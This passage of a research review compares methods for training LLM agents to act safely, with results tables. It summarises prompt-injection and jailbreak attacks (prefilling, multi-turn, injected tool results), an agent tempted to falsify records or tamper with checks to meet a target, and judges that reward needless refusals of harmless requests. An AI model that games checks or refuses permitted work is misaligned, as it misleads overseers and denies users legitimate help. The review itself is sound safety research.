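COMPASS reduces harmful answers by about two-thirds. It also improves factual accuracy, and much of that gain probably comes from the ordinary questions in its training data. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the examples made with Qwen, its harmful answers fell from 27.3% to 14.6% and its factual accuracy rose from 30.1% to 34.1%. The absolute rate of harmful answers depends on which model judges them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used in place of GPT-4o-mini, rated 61.4% of the Qwen agent's answers harmful before training and 27.8% after.

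Imitation produced fewer harmful answers than COMPASS on two of the three sets and on average, although Shen and colleagues say that COMPASS consistently outperforms both of the simpler methods. However, imitation reduced the agent's factual accuracy to below that of the untrained agent. It may have taught the agent to be cautious in general.

The comparison with final-step DPO is more relevant to step weighting. Moving some of the training to earlier steps lowered harmful answers by eight points and raised accuracy by five. Final-step DPO compares only final answers, though, so it is not trajectory-level DPO. COMPASS may also have had more pairs to learn from, because each successful attack gives it three instead of one. The result supports training at the point where the agent starts to go wrong, but it doesn't show how branch pairs compare with whole trajectories.

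Part of the safety gain comes from the agent stopping sooner. On one set of harmful questions, the average number of steps fell from 4.99 for the untrained agent to 3.77 with final-step DPO and 2.58 with COMPASS. Refusing an openly harmful question early is good, but the test's factual questions are ordinary trivia, so they do not show how the agent handles legitimate questions on sensitive topics.

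### A small negative result

In *First-Unsafe-Step Counterfactual DPO for KPI-Gaming in Autonomous LLM Agents*, Uyar reports a failed attempt at similar training. Uyar, an independent researcher, published the study on a personal website, so it deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed paper, but Uyar describes the failures in useful detail.

The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, is under pressure to meet a performance target, which it may be able to do by falsifying records or tampering with a check. A rule-based program finds the first seriously unsafe action in each run. Templates supply safer replacements, such as a smaller step that makes honest progress or a statement that the target cannot be met. DPO trains the agent to prefer these replacements to the original action in the same context.

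In 384 training runs, the agent took a seriously unsafe action only 36 times. These events gave 72 pairs, all from nine of the 24 training scenarios. Uyar then tested the agent on eight new scenarios, with two versions of each and three runs per version:

| Agent | Seriously unsafe runs, out of 48 | Safe runs that met the target, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3 | 6 |
| Prompt encouraging refusal | 6 | 0 |
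| Imitation of the safer replacements | 9 | 0 |
| DPO at the first unsafe step | 6 | 0 |

The differences in unsafe runs are too small to show that training made the agent more dangerous, especially as the 48 runs cover only eight scenarios. There is no sign of improvement either. The trained agent never met its target and never refused, so caution does not explain its loss of useful work. Because the study used so few pairs, and took replacements from templates instead of the model, it provides little evidence of how the method would do with better data. It does show that an ordinary benchmark run can provide very little data.

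### Why unsafe examples are scarce

Every method in this section needs examples of the agent behaving unsafely. A weighted trajectory loss does too, because a weight can only amplify a mistake that is already in the data. Lee and colleagues got more than one pair per attempt because their untrained agent almost never completed a task safely. Uyar's agent made a serious mistake in about one run in eleven. At that rate, finding 475 unsafe events, the number of training pairs in SafeBranch, would take about 5,000 runs. If an agent made such a mistake in only 1% of runs, it would take 47,500.

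Uyar calls this a capability-safety bottleneck, because an agent has to be capable enough to carry out a multi-step violation before anyone can train it on one. More capable agents do not necessarily solve the problem, because if they are also more careful, unsafe runs become rarer again. Each successful round of training also leaves fewer mistakes for the next. The examples also tend to cluster. Two replacements for the same action count as two pairs but teach the agent about only one situation.

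One solution is to provoke the mistakes, as COMPASS does. When Shen and colleagues replaced the guided tree search with random sampling but kept the amount of DPO training the same, harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 28.1%. The quality of the unsafe examples thus mattered at least as much as which step was trained on. The average rate of harmful answers also fell as examples were added, from 27.7% with 500 harmful questions to 23.5% with 1,000 and 18.0% with 2,000, with no sign of levelling off.

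Another solution is to generate synthetic examples. *StepGuard* starts from a plan with one unsafe action and generates four trajectories: the unsafe one, two safe ones that share its opening, and a harmless one that uses the same tools. The harmless trajectory makes it harder for a model to learn that a tool is dangerous in itself. However, synthetic mistakes may differ from the ones the agent being trained would actually make. If the synthetic example attaches the folder to an e-mail but the agent would have shared a link to it, DPO lowers the probability of an action that was already unlikely and may barely change the probability of the real mistake.

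Rewinding the agent's own runs avoids that mismatch, but it requires an environment that can return exactly to an earlier state. This is possible in a simulated kitchen or a test copy of a file system, but not after a real e-mail has been sent or a payment completed. For real robots, Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could intercept the unsafe action and supply a safe one for the same situation, but they have not tested this.

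## Experiments that compare whole trajectories without step weights

Building timing into the comparison of trajectories would simplify training, because nobody would have to find the pivotal step or rewind an environment to it. If a judge ranks an agent that refused at once above one that stopped after five harmful steps, the ranking carries some information about when the run went wrong. But Truong and colleagues expect trajectory-level DPO to learn erratically from runs that end alike but differ in the quality of their middle steps, and an early and a late refusal differ in this way.

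### MOSAIC: refusal as an action

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, tested the idea at Microsoft Research with a method called MOSAIC. At each step the agent works through a short loop:

1. It writes a plan.
2. If it chooses to, it writes a safety check, which considers possible harm, irreversible effects, changes of permission and anything suspicious in the latest tool result.
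3. It calls a tool, gives its final answer, or calls a refusal tool with a reason, which ends the run.

The agent starts each check itself by writing the opening tag, without an outside rule to trigger it, so training can change how often it checks. Refusing is an ordinary tool call, so training can also make refusals more or less likely.

The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some tasks are harmful, some are benign, and some can be carried out either safely or unsafely. The agent attempts each task four times, and GPT-4o compares all six pairs of attempts. It reads both attempts in full, including the plans and safety checks, and picks the better one or declares a tie. It is instructed to expect an immediate refusal of harmful tasks, mark down refusals of benign ones, and favour helping when the case is unclear.

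Each attempt $\tau_i$ then receives the reward

$$R(\tau_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}P(\tau_i,\tau_j)+r_{\text{fmt}}-p_{\text{len}},$$

where $P$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The format reward $r_{\text{fmt}}$ runs from 0 to 2 and depends on whether the agent used the tags and tool calls correctly. The length penalty $p_{\text{len}}$ applies to turns of more than 400 tokens and grows in proportion to the excess, so a turn of 600 tokens costs 0.5. GRPO turns the four rewards into advantages in the usual way.

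### One group of four attempts

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a colleague's private files to a stranger. In the first attempt, the assistant refuses immediately. In the second, it opens the files, packs them into an archive and drafts the e-mail before refusing. In the third, it sends the files after a rambling 600-token turn. The fourth ends early because the assistant writes a tool call that the system can't read. Suppose also that the judge rates the second and fourth attempts as equal, and that the fourth earns 0.5 for format.

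| Attempt | Wins and ties | Format | Length penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate refusal | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5.0 | +1.46 |
| Late stop | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | +0.37 |
| Unsafe completion | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.10 |
| Malformed run | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.73 |

The order is sensible, but the trajectory that stops late still gets an above-average reward. Since GRPO credits all the steps in a trajectory equally, training also reinforces opening the private files and drafting the e-mail.

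The problem reverses as the agent improves. Suppose all four attempts are well formatted, and two refuse immediately, one stops late and one sends the files. The late stop's advantage is then −0.47, so training discourages its harmful opening steps but discourages the final decision to stop just as much. Timing affects training only by changing how the whole run ranks. The agent can still learn to refuse early, because immediate refusals always rank highest and contain no harmful steps, but the ranking provides no clear training signal for recovering from a bad start.

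### Results for three models

Agarwal and colleagues trained three open-weight models and tested them on benchmarks they had not used for training, including AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench. Agent Security Bench covers prompt injection in ten settings, such as finance and online shopping, with more than 400 tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to analyse advertising campaigns, but the agent also receives an injected instruction to open confidential supplier records. A direct injection puts the instruction in the user's message, and an indirect one puts it in the result of the first tool call.

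The table gives each measure before and after training. The untrained models also wrote safety checks, so their prompts seem to have included the same loop. The changes therefore mostly reflect training.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 0.74 → 0.87 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Average harm score | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
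| Benign tasks refused | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.43 → 0.19 |
| Benign score when not refusing | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.75 |
| Direct injections followed | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.29 | 0.19 → 0.28 |
| Indirect injections followed | 0.40 → 0.33 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.28 → 0.39 |
| Tasks without injection completed | 0.90 → 0.84 | 0.44 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.91 |

The halved harm score highlighted in the paper's abstract is Qwen2.5's result. Phi-4 became less safe on all four safety measures in the table, while its over-refusal fell by more than half. Agarwal and colleagues call its losses small, but successful indirect injections rose by 11 points, which is hard to call small. In their interpretation, training corrects each model's main weakness. A simpler description is that the three models moved towards the judge's standard. Before training, they refused 74–94% of harmful tasks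 and 13–43% of benign ones. Afterwards, they refused 87–89% and 15–23%.

A model's refusal rate on harmful tasks minus its rate on benign tasks shows whether it got better at telling the two apart or only changed how readily it refuses. This gap widened from 61 to 72 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and from 51 to 69 for Phi-4, so both got better at telling them apart. For Qwen3 it narrowed from 73 to 66. If a refused benign task scores zero, Qwen3's average benign score on AgentHarm also fell slightly, from about 0.57 to 0.54, while Qwen2.5's rose from 0.44 to 0.52 and Phi-4's from 0.44 to 0.61.

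Agent Security Bench counts a task as complete when the agent closes with a properly tagged answer, whether or not the answer is right. Learning to finish and to use the tags could therefore account for much of Qwen3's large apparent gain in completion rate, since MOSAIC rewards correct format and penalises length. On AgentHarm's benign tasks, Qwen3's output fell from nearly 1,200 tokens per turn before training to 262 afterwards.

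The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks the final state of a simulated system, provides firmer evidence on ordinary work. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 21.0% to 28.5% on the basic multi-turn tasks and by one or two points on tasks with a missing tool or missing information. On PrivacyLens, which tests whether agents leak private details, the leak rate fell from 0.32 to 0.26 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.38 to 0.32 for Phi-4, the two models with published results. However, Phi-4's helpfulness on the same test dropped from 0.87 to 0.76.

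The ICML 2026 abstract of *Learning When to Act or Refuse* adds a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and keeps the same headline figures.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the loop and the refusal tool but without any training. Recorded refusals of harmful AgentHarm tasks rose from zero to over 90% for both models. The zero is doubtful because Andriushchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4o, without such a tool, refused half of the AgentHarm tasks in their comparison. The count may have included only formal uses of the refusal tool. With the loop, GPT-4o also refused 19% of benign tasks and GPT-5 refused 24%. If each of those refusals is scored as zero, the benign score falls from 0.80 to about 0.61 for GPT-4o and from 0.68 to about 0.55 for GPT-5. These drops conflict with the paper's statement that the gains do not reduce usefulness.

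### Does the comparison have to be pairwise?

Two further versions of Qwen2.5 test parts of the method. One removes the separate safety check but keeps the plan and the refusal tool. The other replaces the pairwise comparisons with a scalar reward, for which the judge labels each run on its own as appropriate or inappropriate.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Direct injections followed | Indirect injections followed | Indirect injections refused |
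|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained without checks | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Trained with scalar reward | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Full MOSAIC | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

Pairwise comparison led the agent to refuse more harmful tasks than the scalar reward did (0.87 against 0.79), and fewer injections of both kinds succeeded. Some of the extra refusals reflect general caution, because the agent also refused more benign tasks (0.15 against 0.10). The gap between harmful and benign refusal rates was 72 points with pairwise comparison and 69 with the scalar reward. Pairwise comparison had a clearer advantage in the quality of work on benign tasks the agent did not refuse, scoring 0.61 against 0.54.

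Agarwal and colleagues attribute the advantage to timing, arguing that a scalar score cannot reliably separate an early refusal from a late one. But their scalar judge has only two verdicts, so it was bound to miss such differences. A judge that scored each run from 0 to 10, deducting points for every harmful step before the refusal, could produce the same ranking. The two-valued reward also gives no safety signal when all four attempts receive the same verdict, while pairwise comparison can still rank them. The experiment therefore shows that a finer reward works better than a coarse one, but not whether the finer reward has to come from pairwise comparisons.

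The published results also don't include the step at which the agents refused. AgentHarm gives partial credit for harmful steps completed before a refusal, so the timing can be estimated indirectly. The averages imply a harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of roughly 0.03 for runs that full MOSAIC refused and 0.02 for those refused after scalar training. Given rounding, this difference is too small to be meaningful. Late refusals that follow serious harm seem to be rare on this benchmark under either reward, probably because its requests are openly harmful from the start. If one reward does lead to earlier refusals, the difference would have to show up in tasks where the danger appears later.

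### When refusing is the wrong way to be safe

Removing the safety checks from MOSAIC cut refusals of harmful tasks from 0.87 to 0.59 and the benign score when not refusing from 0.61 to 0.42, which supports the claim that the checks help. Unexpectedly, the agent without checks also followed fewer indirect injections (24%, against 33% for full MOSAIC), although the paper's text describes attack success as rising when the checks are removed.

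Full MOSAIC followed the injected instruction in 33% of runs, refused in 61%, and did neither in 6%. The agent without checks did neither in 48%. It may have stalled in some of those runs, but it completed 94% of tasks that had no injection, so in most of them it probably ignored the injected instruction and carried on with the user's work.

As in the folder example, the user wants the agent to ignore the injection and carry on with the task, but Agent Security Bench treats refusing as equally safe. The judge's instructions divide user tasks into harmful and benign ones and do not mention a benign task with a malicious instruction in a tool result. The share of runs in which the agent neither refused nor followed the injection fell from 16% with the untrained Qwen2.5 to 6% with the full method. More than half of the increase in refusals therefore came from runs in which the untrained model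 had not followed the injection.

After training, Qwen2.5 wrote a check on 72% of its AgentHarm turns, Phi-4 on 30.5% and Qwen3 on only 0.1%. Qwen3 still became much less likely to follow direct injections. Checks evidently help Qwen2.5 to refuse, but a model that reasons at length before every action may not need a separate safety check.

### Whole-trajectory DPO on legitimate requests

MOSAIC ranks attempts the agent makes during training. Plaut (2026) instead applied ordinary trajectory-level DPO to recorded runs in *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. Plaut's tasks are mostly legitimate requests with a hidden risk, so refusal is rarely the best answer.

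The experiments use ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the finished run for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. In another, the agent must dispatch a fire crew, and refusing could be dangerous. Refusing outright usually scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. Offering the user clear options before acting usually scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, and using the tools to find a safe approach and then carrying it out scores 3 for both.

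Plaut ran 27 models and model variants on every task, which produced 3,888 trajectories. Two evaluators, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini, scored every trajectory for safety and helpfulness. Plaut removed references to safety from ToolEmu's helpfulness instructions so that the two scores would measure different things. The training data consisted of pairs of runs on the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points, ranked by safety, by helpfulness or by the average of the two. The loss had no step weights.

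Plaut then trained four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral NeMo 12B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B) under five programmes on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. In two-stage programmes, the model from the end of stage one was the reference policy for stage two. The table averages Plaut's published test scores over the four models and two evaluators, for $\beta=0.1$.

| Training | Safety, out of 3 | Helpfulness, out of 3 |
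|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness | 1.46 | 2.21 |
| Safety | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.05 | 1.83 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.12 | 1.70 |
| Both at once | 1.97 | 1.71 |

Safety training worked. On the metformin task, the untrained Qwen2.5 guessed a dose of 1,500 mg and entered it in the record, but after safety training it asked the user for the dose. On SafeBranch's household tasks, by contrast, agents trained with trajectory-level DPO completed none of the 32 safely. Scoring explains part of the difference, because ToolEmu counts stopping to ask as safe, while the household agents earned credit only for finishing the task. The training data also differed, since some of Plaut's safe runs came from models much more careful than the one being trained. Comparing whole trajectories may be enough to teach an agent to pause, but not to teach it how to do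 a risky task well.

The newest OpenAI models had much higher safety scores than the open-weight ones, so they probably wrote a large share of the preferred runs. An agent trained on these runs could learn partly to imitate their writing style. The scoring also usually counts a dangerous tool call as harmless if it fails with an error. When a run with such a call is the preferred one in a pair, a whole-trajectory loss reinforces the dangerous call along with the rest of the run.

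### What persists, and what safety costs

Plaut expected helpfulness training to undo the safety training, as earlier work on chat models suggested. To measure this, let $S(C)$ be the safety score after training programme $C$:

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S(\text{safety, then helpfulness})-S(\text{helpfulness})}{S(\text{safety})-S(\text{helpfulness})}.$$

A persistence of 1 means the later helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means it removed all of it. In the August revision, average persistence was 0.84 at both strengths of training, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.79–0.90 for $\beta=0.05$ and 0.76–0.94 for $\beta=0.1$. The March version, with three models, gave 0.90 and 0.94. When safety training came after helpfulness training, the corresponding figures were only 0.11 and 0.04, so the safety training removed nearly all of the effect of the helpfulness training.

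The safety gain may have persisted because the helpfulness training that followed was too weak to undo it, even if the gain was not robust. Helpfulness training did not make the untrained models more helpful, with an average score of 2.22 before and 2.21 after. Applied after safety training, it recovered about 0.15 of the 0.53 points of helpfulness that the models had lost. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but does not rule it out. The result is good news for a developer who plans to use the same data and method, but it isn't evidence that safety would survive the heavy training on completed tasks that Hahm and colleagues studied.

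Across all the programmes, larger gains in safety tended to come with larger losses in helpfulness, and a downward-sloping line accounts for 77% of the variation ($R^2=0.77$). Training on both scores at once did not avoid this trade-off, and on average it did slightly worse on both than training on safety and then helpfulness. But the trade-off isn't inherent in the tasks, since GPT-5.1, whose runs were in the training data, scored about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.35 for safety.

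Plaut suggests that combined training may have failed because it had too little data. The rule for choosing pairs left only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs for the combined score, depending on the evaluator, compared with more than 10,000 for each separate score. The loss may also be responsible, because it applies one verdict to the whole trajectory. For example, if an agent looks up a patient's records and then asks one precise question, the look-up makes the trajectory helpful and the question makes it safe, but both steps get the same verdict. Training on the same combined pairs with and without step weights could distinguish between these explanations.

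### Trajectory labels in continuous control

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) tests trajectory preferences on simulated robots, where environments compute cost and reward exactly, so no language model has to judge the result. It starts with a policy trained for high reward and adjusts it with 100 safe and 20 unsafe runs per task. Each run has one label, but the loss compares actions at each state. In safe runs, the loss favours the recorded action over one that the current policy proposes, and in unsafe runs it favours the policy's proposal. An imitation term on the safe actions keeps the policy from drifting.

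Copying a run's label onto every step produces many wrong comparisons, since a safe run can contain risky actions and the policy may propose safer ones. By Verma and colleagues' measure, about 70% of comparisons on the HalfCheetah running task had contradictory labels early in training, and 62% did later. On a walking task, the share fell from 54% to 38%.

The method still reduced average normalised cost across the 12 tasks from 5.65 to 0.36, where anything below 1 counts as safe. Only CarCircle, at 1.23, stayed above the limit. Average reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65. The paper describes this as keeping expert-level performance, which is true of AntVelocity (0.93 before and after) but not of BallRun, where reward dropped from 0.95 to 0.41. Plain imitation of the safe runs kept only six tasks within the limit, with an average reward of 0.57, so adding the comparisons improved both safety and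 reward. Without the imitation term, cost fell further but reward collapsed early in training.

### How far to trust the judges

Both language-agent studies rely on models to judge which trajectory is better, and neither reports how often people would agree with those judgements. In one training run, MOSAIC's judge chose whichever trajectory appeared first in about 60% of comparisons. This would happen if position alone decided one comparison in five and merit decided the rest. Agarwal and colleagues randomise the order, so the bias adds noise without favouring any kind of behaviour. They also report that the judge's verdicts became more consistent during training, though a judge that always preferred refusal would be perfectly consistent too.

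A more serious problem is that the judge's scores can reward needless refusals, as one group of attempts published by Agarwal and colleagues shows. The user asks for a summary of recent research on sound frequencies in therapy, which is harmless. In one attempt the agent finds a research file and summarises it, in another it refuses because the subject needs medical expertise, and in the other two it answers from general knowledge. The judge's comparisons add up to 2.5 for the summary, 2 for the refusal, and 1 and 0.5 for the general answers. If format and length are equal, the refusal gets an advantage of +0.63 and training reinforces it. Agarwal and colleagues defend this ranking by arguing that refusing is better than giving unverified information, but the judge's instructions are that agents should not refuse benign tasks. The verdicts are also inconsistent, because the judge preferred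 the summary to the refusal and the refusal to one of the general answers, but called the summary and that answer a tie.

Because the judge reads the agent's reasoning, the agent could also earn wins by writing reassuring safety checks, whether or not its actions improve. Two of the tests partly guard against mistaking this for real improvement. GPT-4.1 scored AgentHarm, so an agent that had learned only the preferences of GPT-4o, the training judge, should have gained less there. Agent Security Bench uses fixed rules. PrivacyLens is weaker evidence because GPT-4o scored it too.

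Plaut takes more care over this, training each model on one evaluator's scores and testing it with the other's. The two evaluators' average safety scores for 28 models without Plaut's training have a correlation of about 0.95, although the scores GPT-5 mini gives are 0.38 points lower on average. Despite this agreement on averages, the evaluators could still disagree about individual runs, which determine the training pairs.

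The persistence result depends more on the evaluator than the combined figure suggests. Calculated from average scores at $\beta=0.1$, persistence is about 1.01 with Qwen3-32B as the evaluator and 0.69 with GPT-5 mini. Later helpfulness training therefore removed nearly a third of the safety gain as measured by GPT-5 mini, the stricter evaluator, but none as measured by Qwen3-32B. Each evaluator tested models trained on the other's scores, so the difference could come from the training labels as well as from the test.

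## Evidence from chat refusal and from ordinary agent tasks

Two related lines of research include comparisons that are still rare in agent safety. Studies of chat refusal have trained models with and without extra weight on parts of an answer. Studies of ordinary agent tasks have tried several ways to find the step where a run goes wrong, and have compared training on that step with training on whole runs.

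Studies of chat refusal and ordinary agent tasks provide only indirect evidence about safe agents. In chat, the model writes its whole answer before anything happens and sees no tool results along the way. The agent studies involve long runs, but they reward task completion, not safety. An assistant asked to sort forty files would get full marks for sorting them even if it also mailed them to a stranger.

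### Extra weight on the words of a refusal

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out that DPO's training signal fades once the refusal has gained enough probability relative to the harmful answer, even if the refusal is still improbable. They therefore split the loss into two terms, a method they call DOOR. One term trains the model to imitate the refusal, regardless of the gap between the two answers. The other, negative preference optimisation, pushes the harmful answer's probability below its value under the reference policy. During training, they also place the first words of a harmful answer before the refusal, to train the model to refuse even after starting a harmful answer.

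A second version, W-DOOR, gives each token of the refusal its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \omega_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t^s\mid x,y^h_{<k},y^s_{<t})\Big],\qquad \omega_t=\left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t^s\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^s\mid\cdot)}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

Here $y^s$ is the refusal and $y^h_{<k}$ the harmful opening. $\pi^*$ is an ideally safe model, and a model already trained with DPO can be used in its place. The logarithm of the ratio serves as a proxy reward for the token, and $\tau$ reduces its effect. With $\tau=5$, the value in the main experiments, a token gets a weight of 2 if the safer model assigns it 32 times the probability that the reference model does, and 0.5 if it assigns 1/32 of that probability. Words such as "cannot", which turn the answer away from its harmful opening, tend to get high weights.

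The table gives percentages. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker starts with harmless questions and works up to the harmful request. HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Model and training | Multi-turn attack success | Prefilling attack success | HellaSwag accuracy | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
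| Llama-3-8B, original | 52.1 | 54.7 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, DOOR | 48.9 | 5.5 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, W-DOOR | 44.7 | 3.4 | 57.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.4 | 34.6 | 53.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, DOOR | 52.5 | 0.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, W-DOOR | 34.7 | 0.5 | 50.7 | 44.0 |

Training without weights already stopped most prefilling attacks, so the weights could add little there. They made more difference to multi-turn attacks, especially on Gemma, where the attack success rate fell by nearly 18 points. Success rates for two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, changed by less than a point. The weights did not reduce general ability. However, the printed loss for W-DOOR also applies the unlearning term to each token separately, whereas DOOR applies it to the whole harmful answer. If the code does the same, the weights are not the only difference between the two versions.

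The rise in XSTest refusals is harder to interpret because the published rates seem to include harmful prompts. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones for contrast. The rates all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 450, but several don't correspond to a whole number out of 250. Zhao and colleagues treat the rise as possible over-refusal, but some of W-DOOR's 15 extra refusals may have been correct. The figures for DOOR and W-DOOR are also identical on the two models, which may be a copying error.

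### Separate weights for reasoning and answer

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, weight larger pieces of the output, namely the model's written reasoning and its final answer. Ordinary DPO labels both pieces as preferred or both as rejected, but in about 15% of the failures they examined, sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one.

To separate them, an LLM judge scores the harmfulness of each piece. Let $d_r$ be the preferred output's score for reasoning minus the rejected output's, and $d_a$ the same difference for the answers. The loss is then

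$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{d_r}{d_r+d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{reasoning}}+\frac{d_a}{d_r+d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{answer}}.$$

If the preferred output is less harmful by 1 point in its reasoning and by 4 in its answer, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.2 and the answer 0.8. Each has its own DPO loss, so a large margin on the reasoning cannot offset a mistake in the answer.

The formula causes a problem when the preferred output has the worse reasoning. With differences of +1 for reasoning and −3 for the answer, the weights become −0.5 and 1.5. The negative weight reverses the comparison of the reasoning, as it should, but it also leaves the loss with no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing the loss by making the preferred output's reasoning less probable.

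The next table compares three kinds of training on four models. Attack success is an average over harmful requests in their original wording and in 20 disguised forms, such as slang, ciphers and other languages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success: imitation with reasoning | Attack success: DPO | Attack success: weighted DPO | MMLU: imitation with reasoning | MMLU: DPO | MMLU: weighted DPO |
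|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.57 | 9.11 | 3.41 | 44.14 | 41.45 | 45.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.60 | 1.04 | 0.58 | 51.57 | 50.64 | 48.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.42 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 58.93 | 57.98 | 58.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.57 | 3.78 | 0.91 | 55.39 | 41.45 | 54.70 |

Weighted DPO has the lowest attack success on all four models, but the comparison with plain DPO does not isolate the effect of the weights. According to the appendix, the DPO baseline started from a model trained to refuse without reasoning and used preference data from another collection, while weighted DPO started from the reasoning model in the imitation columns. On Llama-2-7B, the difference comes mainly from requests in other languages, where attack success was 26.4% with DPO and 4.1% with weighted DPO. On requests in their original wording, weighted DPO did slightly worse, at 8.4% compared with 6.6% for DPO.

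Hu and colleagues ran one comparison on the same data, with Llama-3.1-8B, and report that the weighted version was better on both safety and general knowledge. This is the more relevant result, but it covers only one model, which has little room for improvement.

Mistral's large drop in MMLU under plain DPO is doubtful because the figure is identical to Llama-2-7B's, including the standard deviation. MMLU also contains no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it would not show whether the weighted models refuse too often. The learning rate mattered far more than any of these choices. On Llama-3.2-3B, raising it fivefold increased attack success from 0.58% to 6.93% and cut MMLU accuracy to 26.1%, about the level of guessing.

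### An alternative counts only if the agent then succeeds

In both chat methods, a model's opinion sets the weight. An agent's environment allows a stricter test, since the trainer can replace one action and see how the run ends. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, build their training pairs this way:

1. An 8-billion-parameter agent attempts a set of tasks, and the trainer keeps the failed runs.
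2. At each step of a failed run, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions.
3. The same stronger model scores the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. The trainer substitutes a high-scoring alternative and lets the original agent carry on to the end.
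5. If the agent now completes the task, the alternative and the original action form a branch pair for ordinary DPO.

The fourth step matters because a good action doesn't help an agent that can't follow it up. For example, if the stronger model proposes a database query whose output the agent cannot read, the run still fails and the pair is dropped.

The tests were 103 text-only questions from GAIA, which need several steps of research and tool use, and 100 search tasks from XBench-DeepSearch. All methods in the table started from the same agent, and the figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

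| Training | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (the starting agent) | 35.9 | 23 |
| ETO, DPO on whole trajectories | 38.9 | 22 |
| DPO at every step, using the judge's scores | 38.9 | 25 |
| IPR, step values estimated from extra runs | 44.6 | 24 |
| Verified critical steps | 49.5 | 29 |

The paper's headline gains of 37% and 26% are relative to the starting agent and amount to about 14 more correct answers on GAIA and 6 more on XBench. In the text, the lead over every other method is at least 5 points on both tests, but the table gives 4.9 and 4. The tests have so few questions that the ranking of the better methods is uncertain, although the advantage over whole-trajectory DPO on GAIA is fairly large.

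Repeated training also casts doubt on whole-trajectory DPO. When Li and colleagues collected new runs and retrained several times, ETO improved at first but fell below the starting agent by the third round on the easiest GAIA questions. Training on verified steps reached 61.5% by the second round and stayed there. ETO's decline fits the theoretical concern that penalising every step of a failed run makes an agent lose good behaviour.

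### Using the point where two runs part

Running each alternative to the end takes a lot of compute. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) uses existing runs instead. For a task that the agent has both completed and failed, the method looks for the turn at which the agent took different actions in the two runs. The preferred action comes from the successful run and the rejected action from the failed one.

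The method first searches for matching situations, in which both runs involve the same customer or booking, the same kind of goal and at least 40% of the same known details. If it finds none, it compares the runs message by message from the start. Matches from the first search give only approximate branch pairs, because the prompt comes from the successful run, while the agent took the rejected action after a somewhat different conversation.

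Tang tested Qwen3.5-9B on 375 simulated customer-service tasks in airlines, retail, telecoms and banking. A separate tool, which suggests sensible sequences of calls and re-ranks the agent's options, raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338. DPO on 161 pairs then raised it to 0.355, a gain of 0.017, or about six tasks' worth of reward. In the airline and retail domains, 40 tasks improved and 25 got worse. Tang built the pairs from the same tasks used for testing and chose the best of 16 training configurations by its score on them, so the gain on new tasks could easily be zero.

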